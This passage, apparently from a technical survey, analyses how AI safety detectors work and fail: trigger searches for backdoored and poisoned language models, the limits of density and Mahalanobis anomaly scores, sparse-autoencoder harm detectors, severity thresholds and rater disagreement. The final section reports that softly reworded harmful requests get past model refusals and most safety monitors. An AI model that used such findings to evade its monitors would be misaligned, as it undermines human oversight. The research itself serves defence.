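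One of their methods tries candidate triggers one by one and ranks them by how often they produce the behaviour. It identified the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked. However, the researchers had added the real trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can recognise a trigger once it is on the list. This is nearly enough for a single-token trigger, since a defender can try the whole vocabulary. But 24,000 tokens can form about 8 × 10²¹ five-token phrases, far too many to test.

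Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. Instead, they produced general jailbreaks that worked for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that some poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak, and they suggest treating this as a warning sign. But it indicates tampering only if clean models of the same kind are harder to jailbreak, and a defender without a clean model for comparison has to assume that they are.

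Their hardest case for any such search has no trigger phrase. They trained some models to write negatively about a famous person whenever that person was relevant, so that a question about an electric-car company's factories drew criticism of its owner. The defender can measure this bias by asking about the person. But a model could also learn the bias from ordinary news articles, and, as with the cats in hats, the model's answers alone would not show whether someone had planted it.

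## What does an anomaly score assume about harm it has never seen?

The backdoor detectors all relied on some idea of how a trigger or a poisoned example differs from ordinary data. An anomaly score also depends on assumptions about harm. It works only if harmful cases are atypical of harmless data and the reference data contain no harmful cases. When these conditions hold, it is very useful in AI safety because developers can fit it to harmless cases alone, while new attacks keep appearing and examples of the worst harms are scarce.

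The assumption that harmful inputs look unusual and harmless ones look familiar can fail in both directions. A polite request for a forged invoice may look like ordinary office work, while a harmless message in a rare dialect may look unlike anything in the reference data. In these cases, an anomaly score would pass the forgery request and flag the harmless message.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced both failures when using image classifiers to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different distribution than the training data. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far the network's activations were from those for the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network had never needed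 to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. The opposite failure occurred with ImageNet photographs that show several labelled objects. A classifier is uncertain how to label such a picture, so its uncertainty-based anomaly score is high even though the picture comes from the training distribution. These scores separated such pictures from out-of-distribution ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

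### Density scores and uniform harm

The simplest anomaly score is an estimate of p₀(x), the density of harmless cases at x, and a low value raises an alarm. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule uses the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x), where p₁ is the density of harmful cases. The two rules agree if p₁ is constant, because the ratio then rises exactly when p₀(x) falls. A density score is therefore the optimal test for harm that is spread uniformly over the space of possible observations. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, credit this interpretation to earlier work by Christopher Bishop.

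Assuming that harm is uniformly distributed may reduce detection only slightly. In the running example, a density score flags values far from zero in either direction, so it is equivalent to the earlier rule that ignores the sign, which catches 66% of harmful cases instead of 75%. But if harmful scores have the same mean as harmless ones and half the standard deviation, the density score has an AUROC of 0.30 and catches fewer than one harmful case in a million at a 1% false positive rate.

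A more accurate density model can make detection worse. In an example from Li and colleagues, harmless data come from N(0,1) and unfamiliar data from N(2,1). A density score that uses the true harmless distribution has an AUROC of 0.86. If the developer wrongly models the harmless data as N(−2,1), the AUROC rises to 0.92, because low density now means a high value of x, where the unfamiliar data lie. Li and colleagues found the same conflict in a network's activations on ImageNet. When they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in a Gaussian model with the identity matrix, the model fitted the training data less well, but detection steadily improved.

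### The reparametrisation argument

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density scores have a more fundamental problem than estimation errors. They propose that, given unlimited data, a method should classify a case the same way however it is recorded, as long as the record keeps all the information. Density scores violate this principle.

A density score can flag different cases depending on whether the developer records X, X² or √X, even though all three carry exactly the same information when X lies between 0 and 1. Suppose X is uniform on [0,1] for harmless cases. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no point looks rarer than another. Now let Y = X². Since P(Y ≤ y) = P(X ≤ √y) = √y, the density of Y is 1/(2√y), which grows without limit as y approaches 0 and is lowest at y = 1, where it equals 0.5. A density score on Y with a 5% false positive rate therefore flags y above 0.9025, which means x above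 0.95. If the developer had recorded √X instead, the density would be lowest near 0, and the score would flag x below 0.05.

The general rule for an invertible function f of one variable is

p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. In more than one dimension, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′. Unlike the density, the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing them divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

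Choosing coordinates for a density score therefore amounts to choosing a distribution for harm. If harmful cases are uniform in Y = X², they have density 2x in X, so they are more common near 1. The density score on X² is the optimal test for such cases, with an AUROC of 0.67, and catches 9.75% of them at a 5% false positive rate. The density score on √X ranks cases in the opposite order, so its AUROC is 0.33 and it catches only 0.25% at the same false positive rate.

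Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any strictly positive density on a convex region, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates under which the density at each point equals the score. This change needs to stretch or compress only one coordinate. Another change of coordinates gives every point the same density.

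Even if a developer trains a network to map harmless data to a known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, a case's density under that distribution need not reveal whether the case is anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh show how to exchange the densities of any two points in two or more dimensions without changing the overall distribution of the data.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose coordinates in order to hide anomalies, but they point out that cameras, file formats and preprocessing already determine which coordinates are used. They built an image out of nearly black pixels and a few white ones, which a person would pick out as anomalies. The white pixels are all almost exactly the same colour, while the dark ones spread over a range of colours with a thousand times the volume, so the two groups have equal density. A density score therefore flags neither group and picks out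 only a particular dark grey as anomalous.

The theorems cover continuous data. Re-encoding a string of text without losing information doesn't change its probability, but choices such as whether to count two spellings as the same word can. The theorems also don't show that density scores fail in any particular representation. Harmful cases may well fall where harmless ones are sparse in a network's activations, but a developer needs evidence about harm to know that.

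### Is the density model to blame?

Researchers became interested in these questions after some surprising failures. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports that a density model trained on pictures of clothing assigns higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. It found that such models learn local pixel correlations and general image transformations, neither of which is specific to clothing.

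Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also attribute these failures to errors in the estimated density. Le Lan and Dinh trace their disagreement with that paper to an assumption about overlap. If clothing and digits never produce the same image, a perfect model of clothing gives digits a density of zero, so any failure must come from an imperfect model. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that the density is positive everywhere, as it would be if the images contained even slight Gaussian noise. Assuming no overlap is reasonable for clothing and digits but much less so for harmful and harmless messages, since people can send the same words for different purposes.

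Both papers still conclude that detection needs an assumption about anomalies. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without restricting which unfamiliar distributions matter. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating the assumption by taking the ratio between the density of ordinary data and a background density that represents a guess about anomalies. This ratio does not depend on the coordinates, but how well it detects anomalies depends on how good the guess is.

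An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much the guess matters. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". The classifier put bottles and cans in that class but could not reliably do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions

Even without a change of coordinates, the densest point of a distribution can be far from typical samples. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is densest at the origin. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of its 1,000 squared coordinates, which has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45. The distance is therefore close to √1,000 ≈ 31.6, and more than 99.9% of samples lie between 29 and 34. The density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical sample, but the region near the origin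 has so little volume that samples practically never fall there.

A density score gives the origin the lowest anomaly score. Suppose harmful cases follow the same distribution as harmless ones, except that each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. They lie about 28.5 from the origin, and the density score ranks almost all of them as less anomalous than almost all harmless cases, with an AUROC below 0.001.

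*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) suggests that density models may rate outliers as likely because of this gap between where a model's density is high and where its samples fall. A typicality test accounts for the gap by flagging cases with unusually high log density as well as those with unusually low log density. In the example, it would catch about 98% of the harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate.

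However, a typicality test can also miss extreme cases. In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, a vector with a first coordinate of 31.6 and zeros elsewhere has a typical distance from the origin, and so a typical density, even though its first coordinate is 31.6 standard deviations from the mean. Typicality also depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. If a developer transforms the data to be uniform, every case has the same density and passes the test.

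### Mahalanobis distance

Developers often apply anomaly scores to a network's activations. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which Heng and Soh's Gaussian score also uses. The anomaly score is the squared distance from an activation vector x to the nearest class mean μ_c:

d(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ_c).

The formula follows from assuming, as in linear discriminant analysis, that every class is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ. Only the distance then makes the density differ between classes, so the class with the smallest distance has the highest density at x. Ranking cases by d(x) is therefore the same as ranking them by their density under the best-fitting class. If the covariances differed, the nearest class would not always have the highest density.

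Linear discriminant analysis uses examples of harm to find the direction in which harm shifts the activations. The Mahalanobis distance is computed without such examples, so it gives every direction equal weight after rescaling by Σ⁻¹. This makes harm harder to detect when there are many activations. Suppose there is one harmless class with independent activations, and harm raises one activation by three standard deviations. The table shows the share of harmful cases that each method catches at a 1% false positive rate.

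| Number of activations | Linear probe on the right direction | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 66% |
| 10 | 75% | 26% |
| 100 | 75% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 2% |

Random variation in the other activations hides the signal. Li and colleagues found that irrelevant directions cause much of the error in real image models. When they used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose which directions to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one model, the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made it harder to detect others, so a developer could not have chosen them in advance.

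### Testing the Gaussian assumption

A developer can test whether harmless activations are Gaussian with a shared covariance, but can't test an assumption about unseen harm. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested both assumptions on image models to find out why the Mahalanobis distance works much better on some than on others. In many dimensions, samples from a Gaussian have nearly the same length, so one of their tests compared the lengths of SwinV2-B's activations with those of samples drawn from Gaussians fitted to them. The real activations varied in length far more, both within classes and between them.

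They also measured how far each class's variance differs from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. A score of zero would mean all classes have the same covariance. SwinV2-B scored 0.26, while a vision transformer on which the Mahalanobis distance was known to work well scored 0.05.

The variation in the length of activation vectors affects detection. In SwinV2-B, short vectors tended to receive low anomaly scores whether or not the image was familiar. Pictures of a single colour often produce short vectors, so the detector can treat them as ordinary, much as a density score treats points near the origin of a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian as ordinary.

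Müller and Hein address this by dividing each activation vector by its length, both before estimating the means and covariance and when scoring new cases. This lowered SwinV2-B's variance score from 0.26 to 0.12. On NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images, it raised the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate from 42% to 69%. Across 44 models and five sets of unfamiliar images, the average true positive rate rose from 57.5% to 65.1%.

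Normalisation lowered average performance on only three models. Two of them were vision transformers trained by the same method as the one with a score of 0.05. Their activations already varied in length about as much as the Gaussian model predicts, so normalisation had little to correct.

Müller and Hein's results suggest that a better Gaussian fit improves detection, while Li and colleagues improved detection by making the fit worse. These results are compatible because the quality of the fit depends only on harmless data, whereas detection also depends on where the anomalies lie. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the best anomaly score varies with the geometry of a model's activations and with how unfamiliar the new images are. They could predict a shortlist of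 good scores for a new model from its geometry alone, but they had trained their predictor on how well these scores performed on unfamiliar images in other models.

### When is detection learnable?

The failures so far concern particular scores, and a better method might avoid them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what any method could achieve. In its framework, a learner sees only ordinary data and picks a detector from a fixed class. The designer specifies a set of possible pairs of distributions, one for ordinary data and one for anomalies. Detection is learnable if, for every pair in the set, the learner's error approaches that of the best detector in the class as the number of examples grows.

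If the set contains every possible pair, they prove that detection is not learnable for any class whose rules differ in what they flag. Even a single overlapping pair makes learning impossible if the share of anomalies is unknown and the class contains both a rule that flags everything and one that flags nothing. In the running example, where harmless cases follow N(0,1) and harmful ones follow N(3,1), the threshold with the fewest total errors is 1.5 if half of all cases are harmful, but 3.03 if only 1% are. The harmless training data are the same either way, so no learner can tell from them which threshold to use.

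AUROC doesn't depend on how common harm is, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility theorem for it. Suppose harmful scores might follow either N(3,1) or N(−3,1). Ranking cases by x gives an AUROC of 0.983 for N(3,1) and 0.017 for N(−3,1), and harmless data give no reason to prefer x to −x. A detector can still be useful when the problem is "not learnable", however. Ranking cases by |x| gives an AUROC of 0.967 either way, compared with the best possible 0.983.

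Even if ordinary and anomalous cases never overlap, detection is not learnable when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the class of rules has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension). Any finite sample leaves gaps where anomalies may lie.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some settings. If inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible distributions of ordinary data, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ordinary distribution, the class of candidate rules must contain one that is nearly the best possible both on the ordinary data and on every anomalous distribution that might accompany that data. This condition limits what anomalies can look like, and ordinary data alone can't confirm that it holds.

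Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the sample size depend on the pair of distributions, which they call non-uniform learnability, while Fang and colleagues require one sample size to work for every pair in the set. Assuming only that ordinary and anomalous cases never overlap still does not guarantee learnability, even if the learner can choose any rule.

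Detection becomes learnable in this weaker sense if anomalies always lie more than a known distance τ from the region of ordinary data. The learner draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and flags everything outside the balls. This rule never misses an anomaly, and its false positive rate shrinks as the balls fill the ordinary region. If that region also has a known maximum diameter, one sample size works for every pair. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for cases where ordinary and anomalous data may be close together but one of their densities changes smoothly, at no more than a known rate. When the ordinary region is convex and its distribution has a density, the learner can use the convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

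These results may help explain why detectors work on benchmarks where unfamiliar images are very different from familiar ones. They are harder to apply to AI safety. The distance τ describes harm that nobody has seen, so a developer can't estimate it from harmless data. Also, the number of balls needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each of 20 activations into two ranges creates more than a million cells, and language models have thousands of activations per layer.

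### Local sparsity in language models

Language-model activations may occupy a much simpler region than their number would allow. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero. In some of the paper's models, it turns 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active for a typical input. The paper's local-sparsity assumption is that similar harmless inputs activate largely the same features, so each neighbourhood of harmless data involves only a small part of the full list.

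The simpler of their two detectors, FreqMask-KM, uses the activations at the end of a model's response. They train the autoencoder on about 206,000 harmless examples and group the resulting feature vectors into 50 to 200 clusters. They keep only the features active most often across all the harmless data. A new case's anomaly score is the sum of the absolute differences between its values for these features and those of the nearest cluster centre. Their other detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster. Its score measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the original activations from those features.

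Chen and colleagues tested the detectors on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. The table shows the average AUROC over the three categories. The Gaussian mixture is a density score that adds up many Gaussians. Only the linear probe learned from harmful examples.

| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.982 |
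| Ministral-8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.983 |

On the larger models, Chen and colleagues' methods trail the probe by about 0.04 to 0.08 in AUROC, which they consider reasonable for methods that don't need harmful examples. The gap is much wider at a low false positive rate. On LLaMA3-8B, where FreqMask-KM comes closest to the probe in AUROC, it catches 46% of harmful cases at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 41% for the Mahalanobis distance and 90.5% for the probe.

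The harmless training data also make the test easier than a real deployment. Although the detectors saw no harmful examples in training, they saw harmless examples from two of the benchmarks that supplied the harmful cases, and the models' own refusals of attacks from the third.

The evidence that local sparsity explains the results is mixed. Harmless clusters do have a simple structure. In LLaMA3-8B, 22 dimensions captured 90% of the variance in the median cluster when using that cluster's most active features, compared with 72 for the full feature space. But when Chen and colleagues gave FreqMask-KM a separate set of features for each cluster, its average AUROC on the five larger models fell from 0.904 to 0.790. The Gaussian mixture, which uses no sparse features, averaged 0.903. Chen and colleagues suggest that such methods exploit local sparsity implicitly, which would be difficult to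 test.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the number of harmless examples FreqMask-KM needs to find the most active features grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. But the theorem concerns how accurately the method learns the geometry of harmless data, and it takes the autoencoder as given. They state that local sparsity alone can't determine whether this geometry separates safe inputs from unsafe ones, because that also depends on the unsafe distribution.

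Detection got worse when the harmless data was unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of text absent from training to the harmless cases, one from a test of common sense and one from conversations with a helpful assistant. A threshold that flagged 5% of familiar harmless cases flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the model. With the new text included, FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750.

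They corrected this by adjusting the scores in each cluster using labels for 1% of the harmful cases and 1% of the new harmless ones. The AUROC of their two detectors rose to between 0.962 and 0.990, and the false positive rate on the new text fell to 4.1% or less. The adjustment works because harmful cases and unfamiliar harmless ones mostly fall into different clusters, so a few labels are enough to identify the suspicious clusters. But the detectors then rely on about 3,000 labelled examples of harm. The test also used the same kinds of harm and the same two kinds of new text as the adjustment, so it doesn't show how the detectors would handle a new kind of harm that falls into other clusters.

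## What breaks when harm is a matter of degree?

Real misuse varies in severity, though the examples so far have mostly treated harmfulness as yes-or-no. Some answers give a criminal only what an encyclopedia would, some supply a working procedure, and many fall in between. We can represent this by assuming that a case's score follows N(θ,1), where θ is its severity. Harmless cases have θ = 0. Harmful cases have θ = 3 in the running example, but may now have any θ above 0.

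"Harmful" is now a composite hypothesis, because it covers a family of distributions, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma requires a single harmful density p₁. A developer could apply the lemma separately at each θ, but might get a different rule each time. Statisticians call a rule uniformly most powerful if it is the best rule at every θ for a given false positive rate.

### The Karlin–Rubin theorem

The likelihood ratio of N(θ,1) to N(0,1) is exp(θx − θ²/2). This rises with x for every positive θ, so the best rule is always a threshold on x. The threshold depends only on the harmless distribution and is 2.33 for a 1% false positive rate. This test is therefore uniformly most powerful, and the developer can use it without knowing how severe the harm will be.

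The general condition is a monotone likelihood ratio. For any two severities θ₁ < θ₂, the ratio of the density at θ₂ to the density at θ₁ must never fall as x rises. Under this condition, a threshold on x is the uniformly most powerful test of whether θ exceeds a cut-off θ₀. This result is the Karlin–Rubin theorem, named after Karlin and Rubin (1956). *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, their paper, includes the normal, binomial and Poisson families as examples. It also covers decisions with more than two options. Under suitable conditions on the loss function, an operator who must pass, review or block each message loses nothing by dividing the range of scores at two points.

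The table extends the running example to lower severities.

| Severity θ | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 57% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.98 |

As θ approaches 0, the true positive rate falls to 1%, the same as flagging 1% of messages at random. This doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. In any family of distributions that varies continuously down to the harmless case, the total variation distance from that case shrinks to zero, and this distance limits the gap between the true and false positive rates.

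If θ is uniform between 0 and 3, the detector catches 27% of harmful cases on average, and its AUROC is 0.81. No other rule based on these scores catches more at this false positive rate, because the likelihood ratio for the mixture of severities also rises with x. The average depends heavily on the mix of severities. If a benchmark contains only cases with θ between 2 and 3, the detector catches 57% of them. If mild cases are the most common, with a density that falls linearly from its peak at θ = 0 to zero at θ = 3, it catches 14%.

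Counting cases exaggerates the loss, since the detector mostly misses mild cases. If damage is proportional to θ, the detector that catches 27% of cases prevents 40% of the damage. If damage grows tenfold with each unit of θ, it prevents 60%. An operator who cares mainly about catastrophic misuse may find the 75% figure more relevant than the 27%.

The harmless hypothesis can be composite too. If a policy permits anything with θ up to 1, the threshold must rise to 3.33 to keep the false positive rate at or below 1% for every permitted severity. The detector then catches only 37% of cases at θ = 3, and an average of 13% of prohibited cases if their θ is uniformly distributed between 1 and 3.

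### When no single test is best

A monotone likelihood ratio is a strong assumption, even with one score. In the earlier example with Cauchy distributions, the best rule for θ = 3 flags only values between about 3.1 and 3.5. For θ close to 0, the best rule at the same 1% false positive rate flags only values between about 0.97 and 1.03. These regions don't overlap, so a developer has to choose which severity to detect well.

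With several dimensions there is usually no uniformly most powerful test, even for Gaussians. If harm shifts the mean of a standard Gaussian by a vector δ, the best score is δᵀx, so each direction of harm has its own best test. The earlier example showed this for two kinds of deception, fabrication and omission, but it can also happen along a single scale of severity. Suppose mild harm has mean (1.5, 0) and severe harm has mean (1.5, 3). At a 1% false positive rate, the best test for mild harm uses only the first coordinate and catches 20% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones. The best test for severe harm, at the same rate, catches 85% of severe cases and 5% of mild ones.

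Two studies provide some evidence about how many directions represent harm in language models. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm, and the probes had high accuracy on held-out data. But each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and a baseline of ten harmless ones, and many different directions would probably have separated such small sets. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) removed the direction that best identified harm from the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. It concluded that the signal was concentrated along the removed direction rather than spread over many. Both studies compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, so neither tested whether a score along a harm direction rises with severity.

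### The margin condition

Learning theory has its own way of describing cases near the boundary. Let η(x) be the probability that a case with observation x is harmful. The classifier with the fewest errors flags x when η(x) exceeds 1/2. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, state the margin condition as

P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α for every t > 0,

where C and α are constants. The left side is the share of cases for which η is within t of 1/2, leaving out exact ties, where either decision is equally good. With α = 0 the condition assumes nothing. A larger α means fewer cases close to the boundary, and in the limit α = ∞ there is a gap around 1/2 that η never enters.

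The condition affects how quickly a classifier learns. A classifier's excess error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds the best possible. When the set of candidate boundaries is simple, the excess error of a good method shrinks roughly as n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), where n is the number of training examples. To cut excess error to a tenth, a developer needs 100 times as many examples if α = 0, about 32 times as many if α = 1, and close to 10 times as many if α is very large. Audibert and Tsybakov showed that some methods can learn faster still if η is smooth enough. A claim that a classifier learns at an optimal rate therefore depends on an assumed value of α, and developers rarely have an estimate of it.

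In the running example, with equal numbers of harmless and harmful cases, η lies between 0.4 and 0.6 for 3.5% of cases. If θ is instead uniform between 0 and 3, the share rises to 18%. The exponent α is 1 both times, because η still crosses 1/2 with a nonzero slope, but C must be about five times as large. The best possible balanced accuracy falls from 93% to 74%.

Harm that varies by degree doesn't by itself violate the margin condition. If a detector could measure severity θ exactly, and everyone agreed that harm begins at θ = 1, then η would be 0 below the cut-off and 1 above it. That satisfies the condition with α = ∞, however many cases lie at 0.99 and 1.01. Cases near the cut-off become hard to classify only when the measurement is noisy or people disagree about the cut-off.

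### Severity, intent and disagreement

A harm score of 0.5 could mean that a request would do a moderate amount of damage, that half the people who send it mean harm, or that half of all raters would call it harmful. Many datasets record only a binary label, so a classifier trained on them can't distinguish these cases.

The severity of the harm a request could cause is separate from the sender's intent. Someone with plainly malicious intent may ask for something almost useless. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call a request dual-use if it seems legitimate but could serve a malicious purpose, depending on how much operational detail the answer contains. If one in a hundred people who send a particular text intends harm, no rule based only on the text can separate that person from the other 99. Information about the sender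 or the answer might help. The operator also has to weigh intent and severity together, because a 1% chance of a disaster may be worse than a certain but trivial harm.

Raters can also disagree when they have the same information. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabeled borderline prompts from WildGuardMix. They trained three classifiers on part of the dataset and, from the rest, selected prompts with an average predicted harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then graded these prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. When the grades were reduced to safe or harmful, the students' agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's κ of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The new binary label differed from the original for 27.5% of the prompts, with changes in both directions.

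Ferrao and colleagues stress that most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. But the safe/harmful line falls between the two middle grades, so a disagreement between those two changes the binary label. If half the labels were "harmful", a κ of 0.55 would mean that two students gave opposite binary labels about 22% of the time.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons why raters disagree: misunderstanding of the task, ambiguity in the policy, and differences in values. They fitted a small set of readable rules to each rater's labels in a dataset of 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although the task was to judge the model's reply. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing,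 which the policy didn't clearly address. Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups, and noted that clarifying an ambiguous policy often requires choosing between values.

Datasets usually settle such disagreements by majority vote. If raters differ only in where they place the cut-off on a single scale of severity, the majority label is the median rater's label. A detector trained on majority labels learns the median rater's cut-off, but those labels don't record how far the other raters' cut-offs were from it.

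A middle grade doesn't always mean moderate harm. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined automated judges that grade the answers of small language models as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. Most disagreements between judges involved the ambiguous grade, rather than one judge calling an answer safe and another calling it unsafe. Ambiguous grades were also more common for garbled or low-quality answers, so the grade partly measures how well the model writes.

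### Is the cut-off a statistical choice or a policy choice?

A cut-off on the severity scale determines which cases count as harmful, and a separate cut-off on the detector's score determines which cases raise an alarm. Data can help set the score cut-off only after someone has decided how bad each outcome is.

Suppose that letting through a case of severity θ causes a loss of θ, and that blocking any case causes a loss of c. Expected loss is lowest when the detector blocks every case whose expected severity, given its score, exceeds c. Estimating expected severity is a statistical problem, but setting c is a policy decision. If half of all cases are harmless and the rest have θ uniform between 0 and 3, then c = 1 puts the score threshold at 1.46, which gives a false positive rate of 7% and catches 51% of harmful cases. With c = 2, the threshold is 2.71, the false positive rate is 0.3%, and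 the detector catches 19% of harmful cases. Each threshold is optimal for its value of c, and no amount of data could show which value is right. The rule uses severity itself, so it doesn't need a line between harmful and harmless cases.

Where to set the threshold is a policy choice, but it hardly matters when scores form two clusters with a wide gap between them, because any threshold in the gap gives nearly the same result. The evidence on borderline prompts suggests that such gaps exist mainly on easy benchmarks. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a filter that gives each prompt a probability of being harmful. On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions, the average score was 0.98, and the share of prompts that got an answer stayed low over a wide range of thresholds. On the unsafe half of XSTest, whose prompts resemble harmless ones, the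 average was 0.87, and the share answered rose substantially as the threshold increased.

Benchmarks can also reflect different policies on what counts as unsafe. The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels prompts safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial prompts as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe. The smallest version had an F1 score of 64.8 in strict mode and 73.4 in loose mode on one benchmark, but 84.3 and 73.0 on another. The reported average uses the better mode for each benchmark, which isn't possible for an operator who has to choose one mode for all traffic.

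Karlin and Rubin's result covers several options, so an operator can also send borderline cases for review. With a single threshold of 0.5, Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter reduced the share of harmful prompts answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but 10.8% of harmless XSTest prompts were refused. They then let prompts that scored between 0.3 and 0.9 through to the model and had the filter check the answers. Refusals of harmless prompts fell to 4.0%, while answers to harmful ones rose to 5.6%. Most of this change came from the new thresholds. The check blocked seven answers to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. The two-stage system did modestly better than a single threshold tuned to the same refusal rate, but not consistently on held-out prompts.

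### The same request in softer words

A score can't be read directly as severity if it also responds to something else. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether scores respond to explicitness, meaning how openly a request states its aim, which is different from severity. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and wrote each one at three levels of explicitness, keeping the intent the same. AI judges verified that the intent hadn't changed, and human annotators confirmed this.

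The main target model, Gemma-4-31B, received each version eight times. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in the bluntest wording, 71 in the middle one and 340 in the softest. For 344 requests, it refused the bluntest version every time but answered a softer one. Two AI graders compared the answers with the original requests and agreed that at least one answer was harmful in 297 of the 344 cases.

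A monitor that screens requests is most useful when the model would otherwise answer. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts and measured their recall separately on requests the target model refused and requests it answered. The first four monitors in the table use only the text, and the other three use the target model's activations. All figures are for the softest wording.

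| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

The linear probe has an AUROC of 0.91 but misses 79% of the requests that matter most. Combining monitors hardly helped, because they tended to miss the same requests. When two monitors were paired so that either could raise an alarm, no pair did better than the best single monitor at the same 1% false positive rate.

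In another experiment, Karne left the text of softly worded requests unchanged but added the average difference in activations between the softest and bluntest versions to Qwen3Guard's activations. The guard then flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%. It flagged 96% when the difference came from soft and blunt versions of harmless requests instead. This suggests that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm, although Karne tried the intervention on only one guard.

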